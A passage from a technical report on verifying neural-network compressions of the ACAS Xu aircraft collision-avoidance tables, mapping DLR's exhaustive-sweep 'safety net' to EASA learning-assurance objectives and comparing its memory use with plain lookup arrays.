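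For VCAS, they proved that no near collision was possible if the other aircraft flew level and the pilot followed each advisory with a fixed acceleration. The result still held when the accelerations varied by 5 feet per second squared in either direction, but not when they varied by 6. For HCAS, the proof guaranteed 1,046 feet of separation with exact turn rates but failed when they relaxed those rates slightly.

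The published proof assumes that the HCAS aircraft flies at 200 feet per second and the other at 185. First attempts with equal speeds could not establish safety, partly because the method overestimated how close the other aircraft could come. The proof does not cover DLR's version of HCAS, because that version uses 200 feet per second for both aircraft. The different networks and the rounding are further reasons it does not apply.

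Manzanas Lopez and colleagues analysed the larger ACAS Xu networks in ten encounters, including a head-on approach and several from the side. They let the starting position of the aircraft vary by 5,000 feet in one direction and 200 feet in the other in each encounter. Two verification tools proved all ten safe. One took about three minutes per encounter on average and the other 39 hours. The study covered only five of the 45 networks, with both aircraft at the same altitude and the intruding aircraft flying straight, and the authors did not claim to cover the whole state space.

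The limits of ten encounters became clear when Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, searched the full range of speeds and positions. Their work is the closest to DLR's design, because they also rounded each state before running the network. They worked backwards from the collisions:

1. They listed all the states that count as a near collision and divided them into small pieces.
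2. For each piece and each possible advisory, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. They rounded those earlier states, ran the network on them and kept only the ones in which it would really have given that advisory.
4. They repeated this until no states remained, which proves the piece safe, or until they reached a state outside the system's range of about 60,000 feet, which means the system can fail to prevent the collision.

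The search usually found a failure within a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the failures on the original networks without rounding, and near collisions still occurred, even though they had assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed commands instantly and an intruder that never turned. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

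Random testing would have found few of these cases. In 1.5 million simulated encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, an average of 17 ended in a near collision. When the aircraft were converging vertically, the average was 0.07, so a tester could quite possibly run ten batches of 1.5 million without finding a near collision.

Bak and Tran also proved safety under narrower conditions. The rounded system was safe against every intruder speed in its range when the aircraft using it flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. At the HCAS speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second, they proved the larger networks safe in about a minute. But they rounded positions to 250-foot squares and headings to steps of 1.5°, which is much finer than DLR's grid at long range, so their proofs do not carry over to that grid.

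Their method suits DLR's system because it only needs to run the controller on a finite list of states, not analyse the network's weights. DLR could apply it to the complete safety net instead of the network, after adapting it from square cells to a grid of distances and bearings. *ACAS Xu Benchmarks* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) provides further closed-loop test cases with simulation code.

### A faithful copy of an imperfect table

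DLR's sweep tests whether the system gives the same advice as the table, while a complete closed-loop analysis of the safety net would test whether following that advice is safe, meaning that it prevents collisions. If the table's advice would turn an aircraft towards traffic in some rare encounter, a system that copies the table perfectly will give the same advice. The error table will replace the network's advice with the table's even if the network's advice was better.

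This is a realistic concern because the program that computes the table weighs the risk of a collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts, using a simplified model of how aircraft move. In VCAS, for instance, the model allows the other aircraft only three accelerations, none above one-eighth of gravity. The advisory with the best score can therefore carry a small risk of collision. Reachability analysis counts any possible collision, however unlikely, so it can reject a system that works as its designers intended. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) addresses this by seeking limits on the probability of a collision for networks of the VCAS type.

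Experiments have shown that matching the table is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. The VCAS networks that Julian and Kochenderfer proved safe under their assumptions gave the table's advisory in only 94.9% of states. When the HCAS proof failed with looser turn rates, they made the system safer by reducing the penalty for alerts, recomputing the table's scores and retraining the networks. The new networks passed with turn rates that varied by 0.2° per second, but they alerted more often. A sweep comparing them with the old table would have marked many of the improvements as errors.

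Julian and colleagues found that, in millions of simulated encounters, their network did better than the table it had learned from on most measures of safety and efficiency, and slightly worse on one operational measure. They attributed the improvement to the network's smooth output, which removed some of the abrupt changes between grid points. A disagreement with the table is therefore not necessarily a mistake. However, the result came from simulation, so it does not exclude rare failures like those that Bak and Tran later found in networks of this kind.

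There is still good reason to copy a table exactly if an authority has already accepted it on the basis of simulations and flight tests, because that evidence can also support the copy. A network that behaves differently needs its own evidence. But those tests evaluated a complete system, including how it handles uncertain measurements and multiple aircraft, and DLR's design copies the table while replacing part of the rest of that system.

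An encounter simulation could measure the effect of that change. A developer would run the same encounters with the reference table as originally used, with the reference table under DLR's rounding rule, and with the safety net. The last two should give identical advisories, so comparing them would check the implementation. Any difference in collisions, alerts or reversals between the first two would come from rounding and discarding the scores. Christensen and colleagues evaluated agreement, memory and speed, so this comparison remains to be done. Another team could do it for HCAS and VCAS using their released networks and tables.

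## Which EASA objectives a safety net meets fully, partly or not at all

DLR's sweep proves that a table-based safety net gives the reference table's advisory at every listed state. Christensen and colleagues argue that this evidence addresses eleven EASA objectives, all among the 28 in the learning management (LM) and implementation (IMP) groups. They list the eleven as "fulfilled or partially addressed" but do not say which are fulfilled and which are only partially addressed. They also describe their list as the first systematic mapping of safety nets to EASA's objectives, so the framework they published in 2024 probably does not make this distinction either.

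### What it means to meet an objective

Evidence meets an objective fully when it covers everything the objective requires, under all the conditions specified. It meets the objective partly when it is the right kind of evidence but omits some of the required activities or conditions. A safety net can also reduce the risk from missing evidence without supplying any of it.

Suppose an objective requires tests of a sensor from −40 °C to 50 °C. A developer who tests the whole range meets it fully, while one who tests only from 0 °C upwards meets it partly. If the second developer adds a monitor that switches to a backup below 0 °C, flights become safer, but the monitor provides no new evidence about how the sensor behaves at −20 °C, so the tests still meet the objective only partly.

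### The eleven claims

The requirements below come from Issue 02, and the arguments come from Christensen and colleagues. The verdicts are this report's own, based on comparing EASA's wording with DLR's evidence.

| Objective | Requirement in Issue 02 | DLR's argument | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | Give numerical limits on how far errors in service may differ from those in development | The sweep includes every listed state, so the difference is exactly zero | Fully, if the requirements include the rounding rule |
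| LM-09 | Evaluate the trained model on the test set and record the result | The sweep gives an exact error count, not an estimate | Fully, if EASA accepts the sweep as the test set |
| LM-10 | Test the trained model against its requirements | Each table entry is a requirement, and the sweep tests them all | Fully, if EASA accepts the table as the specification |
| LM-12 | Verify the trained model's stability over the whole operational design domain (ODD) | The sweep includes every normal, edge and corner case | Partly |
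| LM-13 | Verify the trained model's robustness in adverse conditions | The sweep includes all edge cases, and range checks detect inputs outside the ODD | Partly |
| LM-14 | Confirm the limits from LM-04 with the test set | All the listed states serve as test data | Fully, after a second sweep of the finished combination |
| LM-16 | Confirm that verification of the trained model is complete | The number of states is known, so coverage is exact | Partly |
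| IMP-09 | Verify the inference model's stability | As for LM-12 | Partly, after a sweep on the aircraft's hardware |
| IMP-10 | Verify the inference model's robustness | As for LM-13 | Partly, after a sweep on the aircraft's hardware |
| IMP-11 | Test the integrated inference model against its requirements | The sweep tests every entry, and the manifest assigns every permitted input | Partly, after a sweep on the aircraft's hardware |
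| IMP-12 | Confirm that verification of the AI/ML constituent is complete | As for LM-16 | Partly, after a sweep on the aircraft's hardware |

The method can therefore meet four objectives fully and seven partly. The published results are not yet enough to meet the four IMP objectives even partly, because Christensen and colleagues report results only from a workstation.

### A gap of zero without a separate test set

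LM-04 concerns the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a model's error rate in development, *E*in, and its error rate in service, *E*out. EASA describes a bound on this gap as a statement of probability:

P(|*E*out − *E*in| < ε) > 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest gap the applicant allows for, and δ is the chance that the real gap is larger. One bound in Issue 02 uses the number of training examples, *n*, and the VC dimension, *d*, which measures how many different patterns a type of model can fit:

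gap < √[(*d* × ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *n*]

An HCAS network in DLR's final design has about 21,100 weights and is trained on 53,792 states. If the number of weights is used as a rough estimate of *d*, and δ is 5%, the formula allows a gap of 80 percentage points, which puts almost no limit on the error rate in service. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks and points to bounds from testing instead. With 10,000 independent test examples, a standard test-based bound limits the gap to about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence.

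The sweep needs no such statistics, because it covers every state the network receives. However, the gap is guaranteed to be zero only when the network is combined with the error table. The HCAS networks alone are wrong in 0.35% of states. If those states accounted for 2% of the advisories in real encounters, the networks' error rate in service would be 2% and the gap would be 1.65 percentage points. The combination has no errors at any listed state, so its error rates in the sweep and in service are both zero, however often each state occurs.

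DLR used the same data for training, validation and testing, which is the bigger difficulty. Under DM-06, EASA asks for three separate data sets and says it could relax their independence for low-criticality applications. Collision avoidance is not one of those, so an applicant would need EASA's agreement to depart from the usual method.

The departure is reasonable because the network will never receive a new example. Setting aside a tenth of the HCAS table for testing would remove about 215,000 states from training. The networks would probably get more of those states wrong, which would enlarge the error table, and the developer would learn nothing beyond what the full sweep already shows.

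This defence depends on the rounding rule. EASA lists binning (grouping nearby values) among the ordinary ways to prepare data, and the applicant writes requirements for data preparation under DA-05. If the requirement is to give the table's advisory for the nearest listed state, the sweep and a test of the rounding code together prove that the constituent does so for every measurement within range. The applicant must separately show under DA-07 that this requirement is the right one, and the sweep provides no evidence for that.

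For LM-10, EASA also asks for an analysis showing that the test cases cover all the requirements. DLR's evidence is strongest here because the test cases and the requirements are the same list. The HCAS networks fail about 7,500 of these tests. Under LM-16, the applicant has to justify such discrepancies, and the stored correction for each one serves as the justification.

LM-14 needs a little more work than DLR describes. If the same sweep both sets the bound and confirms it, a fault in the comparison program affects both steps. For example, a program that skipped the last row of each grid would miss the network's errors there and then report that no errors remained. A second program, written by other engineers, could sweep the finished combination and count the disagreements.

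The sweep also changes which tools the applicant has to trust. Under LM-03, the applicant documents how far its case relies on the training environment and qualifies that environment accordingly. A fault in the training software would show up in the sweep as more errors, so the applicant could claim not to rely on that software at all. The comparison program, which is far simpler, would need the scrutiny instead.

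### Stability is a comparison between neighbouring states

Christensen and colleagues argue that separate stability tests are unnecessary because the sweep evaluates every point in the discretised ODD. But the sweep compares each advisory with the reference table, not with the advisories for slightly different inputs, as a stability test would.

A safety net can therefore pass the sweep even where sensor noise would make it alternate between opposite turns.

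The missing test would need only a short program to list every pair of neighbouring states with opposite turns, out of about 6.3 million pairs in the HCAS grids. The program would not need the networks, because the safety net gives the same advisories as the table. Choosing the limit takes more thought. Under LM-02, EASA expects the applicant to choose measures of stability and acceptable levels, using disturbances representative of the ODD. For instance, an applicant might require that a bearing error of 1° never reverses a strong turn. DLR sets no such limit, so its evidence meets LM-12 only partly.

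### Inputs outside the grid

For LM-13, EASA expects tests at the edges of the ODD, tests with inputs outside it, and "adversarial" tests, which use inputs that may disrupt the model but that no requirement mentions. EASA considers formal methods (mathematical proofs about a model) promising for this objective but says they currently seem limited to local evaluations. The sweep goes further by finding every wrong advisory on the whole grid, including any that an attacker could look for.

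It does not include inputs outside the grid. Christensen and colleagues say that range checks can detect these reliably and that the wider system must deal with them. Such inputs are not exotic, because HCAS and VCAS cover less than the standards for the full systems:

- HCAS stops at a distance of 56,000 feet, while the ACAS Xu standard requires surveillance of head-on traffic out to about 85,000 feet.
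- VCAS stops at a vertical rate of 100 feet per second, while the standard's design maximum is about 167. If the system rounded an aircraft climbing at 150 feet per second down to 100, its predicted altitude would be 2,000 feet too low after 40 seconds.
- HCAS permits only one speed for each aircraft, 200 feet per second. A strict range check would reject an aircraft flying at 203, and without a check the system would treat an aircraft flying at 400 as if it were flying at 200.

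For speed, the developer would therefore have to choose a tolerance and show that the advisories remain safe within it. The developer would also have to decide what the system does after a rejection. It could withdraw its advice, which leaves the pilot without help during an encounter, or hand over to a conventional backup. With a larger grid, fewer inputs would fall outside it, but some always would.

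These gaps also affect LM-16. This objective includes checking that the tests cover all pairs of ODD parameters, which the sweep does because it covers every combination of the parameters. It also includes confirming that the stability tests cover the whole ODD, which an applicant cannot do until it has run those tests.

### From the workstation to the aircraft

The IMP objectives concern the network as it runs on the aircraft. For IMP-11, EASA names two minimum test environments, one where the constituent runs on the target platform and one where it is part of its subsystem, with representative connections to the sensors and other equipment.

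The hardware matters because processors can round differently, which may change the advisory chosen when two are nearly tied. DLR's files use 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven significant digits. So (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the first addition rounds away the 1, whereas 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. Two processors that add the same terms in different orders can therefore get slightly different outputs.

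A change is dangerous only if the network was right on the workstation and is wrong on the aircraft, because the error table then has no entry for that state and the wrong advisory reaches the pilot. If the network was wrong on the workstation and is right on the aircraft, the error table still supplies the correct advisory, and the entry is just unnecessary. The VCAS networks supply the advisory in about 35.7 million states. If the new hardware changed the advisory in one in a million of them, the pilot could receive an uncorrected wrong advisory in about 36 states.

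Repeating the sweep on the aircraft's computer would find them all. The applicant would also not need to analyse the differences between the two platforms, because IMP-07, which requires that analysis, does not apply when the applicant verifies all the model's properties on the target platform.

An applicant who cannot run the full sweep there could use a safety margin. If the applicant can prove that no output changes by more than *t* between the two computers, the advisory can change only where the highest output leads the next by 2*t* or less. The applicant would store the correct advisory for all those states, even though the network got them right on the workstation. With DLR's present storage format, 100,000 extra VCAS entries would take about 27 MiB. The value *t* fits EASA's process because IMP-01 already includes setting tolerances for comparing the trained and inference models.

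Any later compression would also need a new sweep. Christensen and colleagues suggest pruning (removing weights) and quantisation (storing weights with fewer digits) to save memory. Both can alter the outputs far more than a change of processor can.

The choice of processor is easier because DLR's system does not need a graphics processor. EASA warns that graphics processors need their own guidance, partly because the timing of their operations can vary. On the workstation, HCAS took 33.2 microseconds per advisory on the graphics processor and 20.2 on the CPU, because the networks are so small that moving data to the graphics processor takes more time than using it saves.

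Even a perfect sweep on the aircraft's computer would not fully satisfy IMP-11. The implementation requirements include worst-case execution time, but DLR reports averages. The sweep also bypasses the sensors. HCAS stores bearings in radians, so if the interface sent degrees by mistake, the system would treat 2° as 2 radians, or about 115°. A range check would accept this value because it is within the permitted range. Only a test with realistic sensor connections would reveal the fault.

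### Whether the network counts as a surrogate model

Issue 02 also has two objectives that Christensen and colleagues do not list. Both concern surrogate models, which are fast approximations of slower, more detailed models. Under SU-01, the applicant records how accurate the detailed model is. Under SU-02, the applicant identifies and mitigates the extra uncertainty that the approximation introduces.

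Like surrogates, DLR's networks replace the output of a large computation, get all their training data from that computation, and are smaller and easier to run. But EASA introduces surrogates as tools for engineering work, such as predicting how a structure behaves when building a prototype would be impractical. The reference table contains decisions rather than a simulation of a physical object, and the network makes those decisions in flight. On this reading, the two objectives do not apply, although EASA does not explicitly exclude such a network.

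The classification also affects the rules on data. EASA prefers test sets drawn from real data but allows surrogates to rely entirely on data from the detailed model. If the network is a surrogate, the applicant can use this exception but must meet SU-01 and SU-02. Otherwise, the applicant avoids those two objectives but has to justify a test set that contains no real encounters. In either case, the training and test data must not overlap.

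An applicant would be sensible to address SU-01 even if EASA did not insist. The objective would require evidence of how well the reference table handles real encounters, which the sweep does not provide because it assumes the table's advice is correct. For SU-02, the sweep eliminates the network's errors at the listed states, but the applicant would still have to address the uncertainty from rounding and from discarding the scores.

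### Work outside the eleven objectives

Christensen and colleagues say that a safety net can streamline certification, and they do not claim that it covers everything. The applicant still has a good deal to do:

- Operating conditions. Someone has to describe the intended operation and define the ODD before anyone can lay a grid over it. DLR takes its description from earlier work, which assumes European Class C airspace and aircraft that all broadcast their positions by radio (ADS-B). This can be a project in itself. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, notes that EASA does not prescribe a format for these definitions. The thesis develops one, based on ISO 34503, and uses it to write separate ODDs for HCAS and VCAS.
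- Data management. The reference table makes labelling easy, because it already contains the answers. EASA also wants data that follow the right distribution, and a grid does not show how often each situation occurs. This makes no difference to a full sweep, but it means that the figure of 99.65% for HCAS is a share of states and not of real encounters.
- Explainability. Under EXP-04, the system should indicate how confident it is in its output, and DLR's design includes no such measure. Under EXP-09, it should provide the means to record what investigators need after an accident. Investigators could easily check whether the system gave the table's advisory, but they would have to study the original computation to learn why the table contains it.
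- Human factors. DLR assumes that the pilot judges whether an advisory is safe before following it. The sweep provides no evidence that pilots can do this in the time available.
- Information security. If an attacker changed the reference table before training, the network would learn the false entries, and the sweep would compare it with the same false entries and find nothing wrong. The developer therefore has to protect the table itself. False ADS-B messages are another risk, because they can describe an aircraft that does not exist in a state that the grid includes.

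DLR also leaves out some objectives that its work could support. A sweep on the aircraft's computer would satisfy most of IMP-08, the inference model's counterpart to LM-09. Training each network design five times produced data on how much chance affects the result. This data is relevant to LM-11, the objective on the stability of the learning algorithm.

### What a monitored safety net contributes

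EASA suggests a monitor with a conventional backup for SRM-02, but this arrangement does not provide evidence for any of the eleven objectives. It does help with explainability. Input checks support EXP-05, output checks support EXP-06 and confidence checks support EXP-07. EXP-08 requires the results of these checks to be recorded.

A table-based safety net may not meet SRM-02, even though EASA allows means other than a monitor and the error table stops wrong advisories from reaching the pilot. SRM-02 deals with the risk that remains after learning assurance. Once the sweep is complete, most of that risk comes from unstable advisories, inputs outside the grid and changes in hardware. The error table lists only states where the sweep found an error, so it doesn't protect against the first two, and it protects against hardware changes only if the developer adds a margin for them.

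A collision-avoidance system may therefore need both designs. The error table would correct the network's known errors, and a separate monitor would check each measurement against the permitted ranges. If a measurement failed the check, the monitor would alert the pilot and start the backup.

### Whether EASA requires outputs to be 100% correct

Christensen and colleagues write in their abstract that their safety nets guarantee 100% correct outputs on the grid, "as required by EASA guidelines", but they write in their introduction that the built-in protection exceeds EASA's requirements. The wording of Issue 02 supports the claim in the introduction.

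None of the LM, IMP or SRM objectives requires a model to be right every time. Under LM-02, the applicant defines acceptable levels for the measures of quality, which EASA says generally depend on the use case. The tolerances in LM-04 would be pointless if the only acceptable error rate were zero. EASA also expects applicants to use the measured performance in the safety assessment, which can then show whether the remaining errors are tolerable.

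The 100% figure comes from DLR's own functional requirement that the constituent agree with the table at every listed state. Christensen and colleagues derive this requirement from the collision-avoidance standards and describe it as stricter than a conventional accuracy target. Once an applicant adopts such a requirement, EASA expects the applicant to verify it, under LM-10 for the trained model and DA-10 for the constituent, so EASA indirectly requires complete agreement.

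Another applicant could require agreement in 99.9% of states, show in the safety assessment that errors in the other 0.1% are tolerable, and meet the same objectives without an error table. This would be difficult for collision avoidance, where a single wrong turn can be catastrophic. It is more realistic for a function whose errors the crew would notice and correct.

### The new numbering in Proposed Issue 03

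Proposed Issue 03 replaces the old numbers with codes for technology, phase and number. The technology letters appear to stand for supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning and for knowledge-based AI, so the "SU" in SU-LM-11 has nothing to do with surrogate models. Christensen and colleagues match the eleven objectives as follows:

| Issue 02 | Proposed Issue 03 |
|---|---|
| LM-04 | S-LM-06 (before testing) and SU-LM-14 (after testing) |
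| LM-09 | SU-LM-10 |
| LM-10 | SU-LM-11 |
| LM-12 | SU-LM-12 |
| LM-13 | SU-LM-13 |
| LM-14 | SU-LM-14 |
| IMP-09 and IMP-10 | SU-IMP-07 |
| IMP-11 | SU-IMP-06 and SU-IMP-07 |
| LM-16 and IMP-12 | SUR-DA-14 and SURK-DA-15 |

The match is provisional, and Christensen and colleagues leave a full mapping until EASA has finalised the document.

The split of LM-04 matters most for DLR. The sweep satisfies SU-LM-14, the part that comes after testing, under the same conditions as it now satisfies LM-04 and LM-14. For S-LM-06, the part that comes before testing, Christensen and colleagues offer no evidence, and they acknowledge that statistical bounds remain too loose for large networks. The new numbering therefore weakens their argument, although they say it does not, because under Issue 02 they could answer all of LM-04 with the sweep.

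An applicant might fill this gap with the proof behind the error table. The proof holds regardless of how well the trained network performs, so it gives a bound of zero before training starts. But it applies only to the combination, so it would not help if EASA wanted a bound for the network alone.

Merging the IMP objectives could also affect how an applicant reports its results. Under Issue 02, an applicant with complete requirements tests but a gap in stability can report full coverage of IMP-11 and partial coverage of IMP-09. SU-IMP-07 combines stability and robustness with part of the requirements testing, so the same gap would leave the whole objective partly covered.

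## Whether the neural network is worth having when a complete table exists

Most of the learning-assurance work for a table-based safety net arises because DLR replaces the reference table with neural networks. An aircraft that carried the reference table would contain no learned model, so its developer could certify the lookup under ordinary software rules. The developer needs the reference table to build the error table anyway, so a critic can reasonably ask why the developer doesn't just install the reference table.

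The developer needs the reference table only on the ground, for training and for the sweep, and a workstation can hold a table far too large for a flight computer. In ACAS X itself, by contrast, the lookup table is encoded in advance and loaded into the avionics, according to an expert quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation.

The benefit of the network is that it needs less memory than the table. The combined system is no more accurate, because it gives the same advisories as the table. It isn't faster either, since reading an array takes one address calculation and one memory access, while an HCAS network needs a multiplication and an addition for each of about 21,000 weights. When Julian and colleagues first replaced the ACAS Xu table with a single large network, each advisory took 50 times as long to compute. They had to split the network into 45 small ones to match the table's speed.

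### Networks against plain arrays

HCAS and VCAS are small enough to test the memory benefit with simple arithmetic. DLR's design uses only the best advisory for each state, so the fair alternative is an array that lists those advisories in a fixed order. The array does not have to store any coordinates, because the program can work out where each entry is. In an HCAS grid, if *i*, *j* and *k* number the distance, bearing and heading from zero, the position is:

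position = (*i* × 41 + *j*) × 41 + *k*

The table below compares this array with the safety nets. The sizes of the released safety nets come from Christensen and colleagues, and the other figures are this report's own arithmetic.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Listed states | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| All scores, four bytes each | 41 MiB | 1,250 MiB |
| Array, one byte per advisory | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |
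| Array, three or four bits per advisory | 0.8 MiB | 17.4 MiB |
| Safety net as released | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Safety net, plain binary error table | 3.3 MiB | 15 MiB |
| Safety net, packed error table | 3.2 MiB | 4.5 MiB |

As released, both safety nets are larger than a simple array of the advisories. For HCAS, storing the errors more efficiently cannot change this, because each network alone takes up about 84 kB, while the 53,792 one-byte advisories it replaces take up about 54 kB. Networks with 50 units per layer would need only 0.85 MiB in total, but the packed array would still be slightly smaller.

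VCAS is different because its problem is the storage format. An entry in the error table costs more than an entry in the array, since it has to record which state it belongs to. The network saves memory only if:

network + (errors × bytes per error) < states × bytes per advisory

The released k-d tree uses 280 bytes per error, so the VCAS networks would have to be right in about 99.66% of states to use less memory than the one-byte array, but they are right in only 97.77%. At 17 bytes per error, they could be wrong in up to 5.6% of states and still save memory. Multiplying the number of errors by 17 bytes and adding the size of the networks gives about 15 MiB, so the estimate of 20 MiB by Christensen and colleagues seems cautious.

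Christensen and colleagues also suggest replacing the coordinates with packed grid positions. A VCAS position fits into 22 bits and an advisory into four, so each error would need four bytes. The whole system would then take about 4.5 MiB, roughly a quarter of the packed array. Few developers would take on EASA's learning-assurance objectives to save 13 MiB on a computer with 512 MB.

In fairness to DLR, nobody needed to compress HCAS and VCAS. Julian and Kochenderfer published them as "notional examples" for research, and Christensen and colleagues chose a format that is easy to audit over the smallest possible one. The arithmetic shows that these two systems cannot demonstrate the method's benefit, so a demonstration has to come from larger systems.

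### Where the 4 GiB baseline comes from

Christensen and colleagues compare both safety nets with a 4 GiB table, which makes HCAS about 860 times smaller and VCAS about 18 times smaller. But the 4 GiB figure belongs to a different system, ACAS Xu, whose tables Pagetti puts at 4 GB before compression. Other sources put the horizontal table at anywhere from just over 2 GB to 3.23 GB, presumably because the versions and formats differ.

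The ACAS Xu table described by Julian and colleagues has 120 million states, 56 times as many as HCAS, mainly because it covers a range of speeds for both aircraft where HCAS allows only one. It also stores five four-byte scores for each state, 20 times as much data as a one-byte advisory. A developer who reduced the grid to the size of HCAS and discarded the scores would shrink the table by a factor of about 1,100, from 2.4 GB to 2.1 MiB, without training a network.

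The released safety nets are about nine times smaller than the score tables for the same grids for HCAS and six times smaller for VCAS. Christensen and colleagues warn about applying the sizes to a certified product, but they still use the 4 GiB figure in their conclusion.

The baseline suits VCAS even less, because VCAS imitates the vertical system, ACAS Xa, whose tables are much smaller. *Compression of Optimal Value Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (Kochenderfer and Monath, 2013) describes how the 534 MB of tables in an early version were compressed by halving the precision of the scores, sorting them within each state and storing identical blocks only once. A general-purpose program such as LZMA would have compressed the data further, but the aircraft could not then have read single entries quickly enough. Julian and colleagues judged this block compression adequate for ACAS Xa.

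Christensen and colleagues write that ACAS X cannot run on current avionics hardware, but this is doubtful for the vertical system, ACAS Xa. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo* presents ACAS Xa as another way to meet existing international requirements, which suggests that some available hardware can run it, though not necessarily the 512 MB computer that Christensen and colleagues use for comparison.

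For the horizontal system, the difficulty is more one of cost. Modern computers can easily hold 2 GB, as Julian and colleagues point out, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. They wanted a version that would run on older equipment and considered anything below 120 MB small enough. So a network is worth having if its learning assurance costs less than certifying a computer with more memory.

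### The scores are what make the table large

The existing ACAS Xu table would meet the 120 MB target without a network if the aircraft needed only the advisories. An array of advisories for the 120 million states would take up 120 MB at one byte per state, or 45 MB at three bits. But ACAS Xu needs the advisories' scores to handle uncertain measurements and multiple aircraft, and it also adjusts them in flight. After a strong turn, for example, it lowers the scores for "clear of conflict" and weak turns so that the alert does not end too early.

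Conventional compression works poorly if it has to preserve the scores. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues tried a method they called origami, which folds the table by exploiting its left-right symmetry and merging nearly identical parts. It reduced the table from 3.23 GB to 812.6 MB and changed the best advisory in 0.34% of states. Stronger compression reduced the table to 172.7 MB but changed the best advisory in almost 12% of states. Their neural network needed 2.4 MB and changed the best advisory in about 2% of states.

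This is the strongest case for a network, but DLR's design does not benefit from it because one-hot training discards the scores. An error table could store corrected scores instead, but a network almost never reproduces a score exactly, so the developer would have to decide which deviations matter. In the same experiment, the network changed the ranking of the best two advisories in 23.8% of states. Correcting all of these would take about 29 million entries. Each entry would hold five two-byte scores and a four-byte position, so the table would need about 400 MB, more than three times the target for older equipment.

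### What full-scale ACAS X would need

The full-range grids that Christensen and colleagues estimate would have about 1.2 billion states per partition for ACAS Xu and 130 million for ACAS Xa, where a partition is the part of the grid that one network handles. They don't give the number of partitions. The following figures assume 40 and nine, as in the small systems, and the same error rates:

| | ACAS Xu | ACAS Xa |
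|---|---|---|
| States in all partitions | 48 billion | 1.17 billion |
| Packed array of advisories | 18 GB | 585 MB |
| Error table, packed | 840 MB | 104 MB |
| Error table, k-d tree | 35 GB | 7.3 GB |

At this scale, using a network can determine whether the system fits in memory. The packed array for ACAS Xa slightly exceeds 512 MB, while the packed error table leaves most of that memory free for the networks and other software. For ACAS Xu, the error table is more than 20 times smaller than the array but still too large. To fit, even with nothing else in memory, the networks would have to be wrong in fewer than about 0.2% of states, compared with 0.35% for HCAS.

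It is less certain that anyone needs such a large grid. It would have 400 times as many states as the existing ACAS Xu table, whose designers removed states wherever the scores changed smoothly. On that smaller table, a network with a 2% error rate and a packed error table would take up about 12 MB, compared with 45 MB for the packed array, but both would run on older equipment. One clear advantage of the larger grid for DLR's design is that it allows more than one speed.

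Nobody has yet built a table-based safety net of this size, and several things could go wrong:

- Accuracy. An ACAS Xu network would have five inputs instead of three, and its advisories would depend on both aircraft's speeds. Christensen and colleagues expect the networks to grow with the complexity of these advisories, but they have not measured by how much.
- Training. The VCAS networks took 269 hours for 36.5 million states. At the same rate, 48 billion states would take one workstation about 40 years, so the developer would need many machines or a faster method.
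- The sweep. At 46.4 microseconds per state, a desktop processor would need 26 days. A flight computer 100 times slower would need seven years, so repeating the sweep on the aircraft's hardware would be practical only with many identical units working in parallel.
- Previous advisories. HCAS and VCAS represent the last advisory with a single number. The standards also record details such as whether the two aircraft have coordinated their manoeuvres, which could increase the number of partitions.

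As a much smaller first test, a team could add a range of speeds to HCAS, retrain the networks and see whether the share of errors rises or falls as the grid grows. If the share rises, the error table will grow faster than the grid, and the network's advantage over a plain array will shrink.

### Where enumeration stops

Each additional input multiplies the number of states. With ten values per input, six inputs give a million states and twelve give a trillion. At the speed of the VCAS system, a desktop processor could check about 680 billion states in a year.

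Even very small camera images have too many possible versions for a complete table. Forty black-or-white pixels can form 1.1 trillion different images. An 8 by 8 image of such pixels, too coarse to show a runway, has about 18 billion billion versions, and checking them all would take 27 million years. With 16 by 16 pixels and 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images has 617 digits.

Even with a faster computer, nobody could supply the right answer for each image. Most possible images are random noise, for which "where is the runway?" has no useful answer. Rounding doesn't help either. Encounters that round to the same grid point are similar by construction, but two images with nearly the same pixels can differ in whether a small aircraft is standing on the runway.

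Most functions with a complete reference are ones that engineers already describe with tables or formulas. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* mentions control and navigation as areas where compressing lookup tables with neural networks is becoming common. Typical examples would be autopilot settings for different speeds and altitudes, an engine's fuel schedule, take-off speeds for different weights and temperatures, and a map of the difference between magnetic and true north.

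Most of these tables are too small to need a network. A take-off table with 30 weights, 20 temperatures, 15 airport altitudes and four flap settings has 36,000 entries and takes up 72 kB at two bytes per entry. Many also contain continuous quantities, such as fuel flow, instead of a choice among a few advisories. The developer would then have to set a tolerance, because a network would match almost none of these values exactly.

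The reference could be a slow program that engineers have already verified, instead of a stored table. It could calculate the right answer for each state during the sweep, even if it took too long to run in flight. The network would then save time, but the developer could still store the program's answers in a plain array if they fitted. At three bits per answer, 512 MB holds about 1.4 billion answers. With the hardware considered here, a table-based safety net is therefore most useful for functions with more states than that, up to the several hundred billion that a developer can realistically sweep.

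## Whether a safety net can support highly critical functions

DLR chose ACAS Xu, a function with a demanding assurance level, for its table-based safety net. Manufacturers normally develop the software behind TCAS II advisories to level B, because an undetected wrong advisory counts as hazardous. The level for ACAS Xu equipment would depend on its own safety assessment, but there is no obvious reason to expect a lower one. Since EASA does not yet accept learned items at level A or B, a developer would want to know whether a safety net can justify a lower level for the network.

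### How a backup can lower the required level

Conventional practice permits this for some architectures. Under ARP4754, engineers work out which combinations of errors could lead to a failure condition. An item that can cause the condition alone needs the full assurance level. If two independent items must both go wrong, the engineers can choose lower levels:

| Severity of the failure condition | One item alone | Two independent items, unequal levels | Two independent items, equal levels |
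|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | A and at least C | B and B |
| Hazardous | B | B and at least D | C and C |
| Major | C | C and a lower level | D and D |

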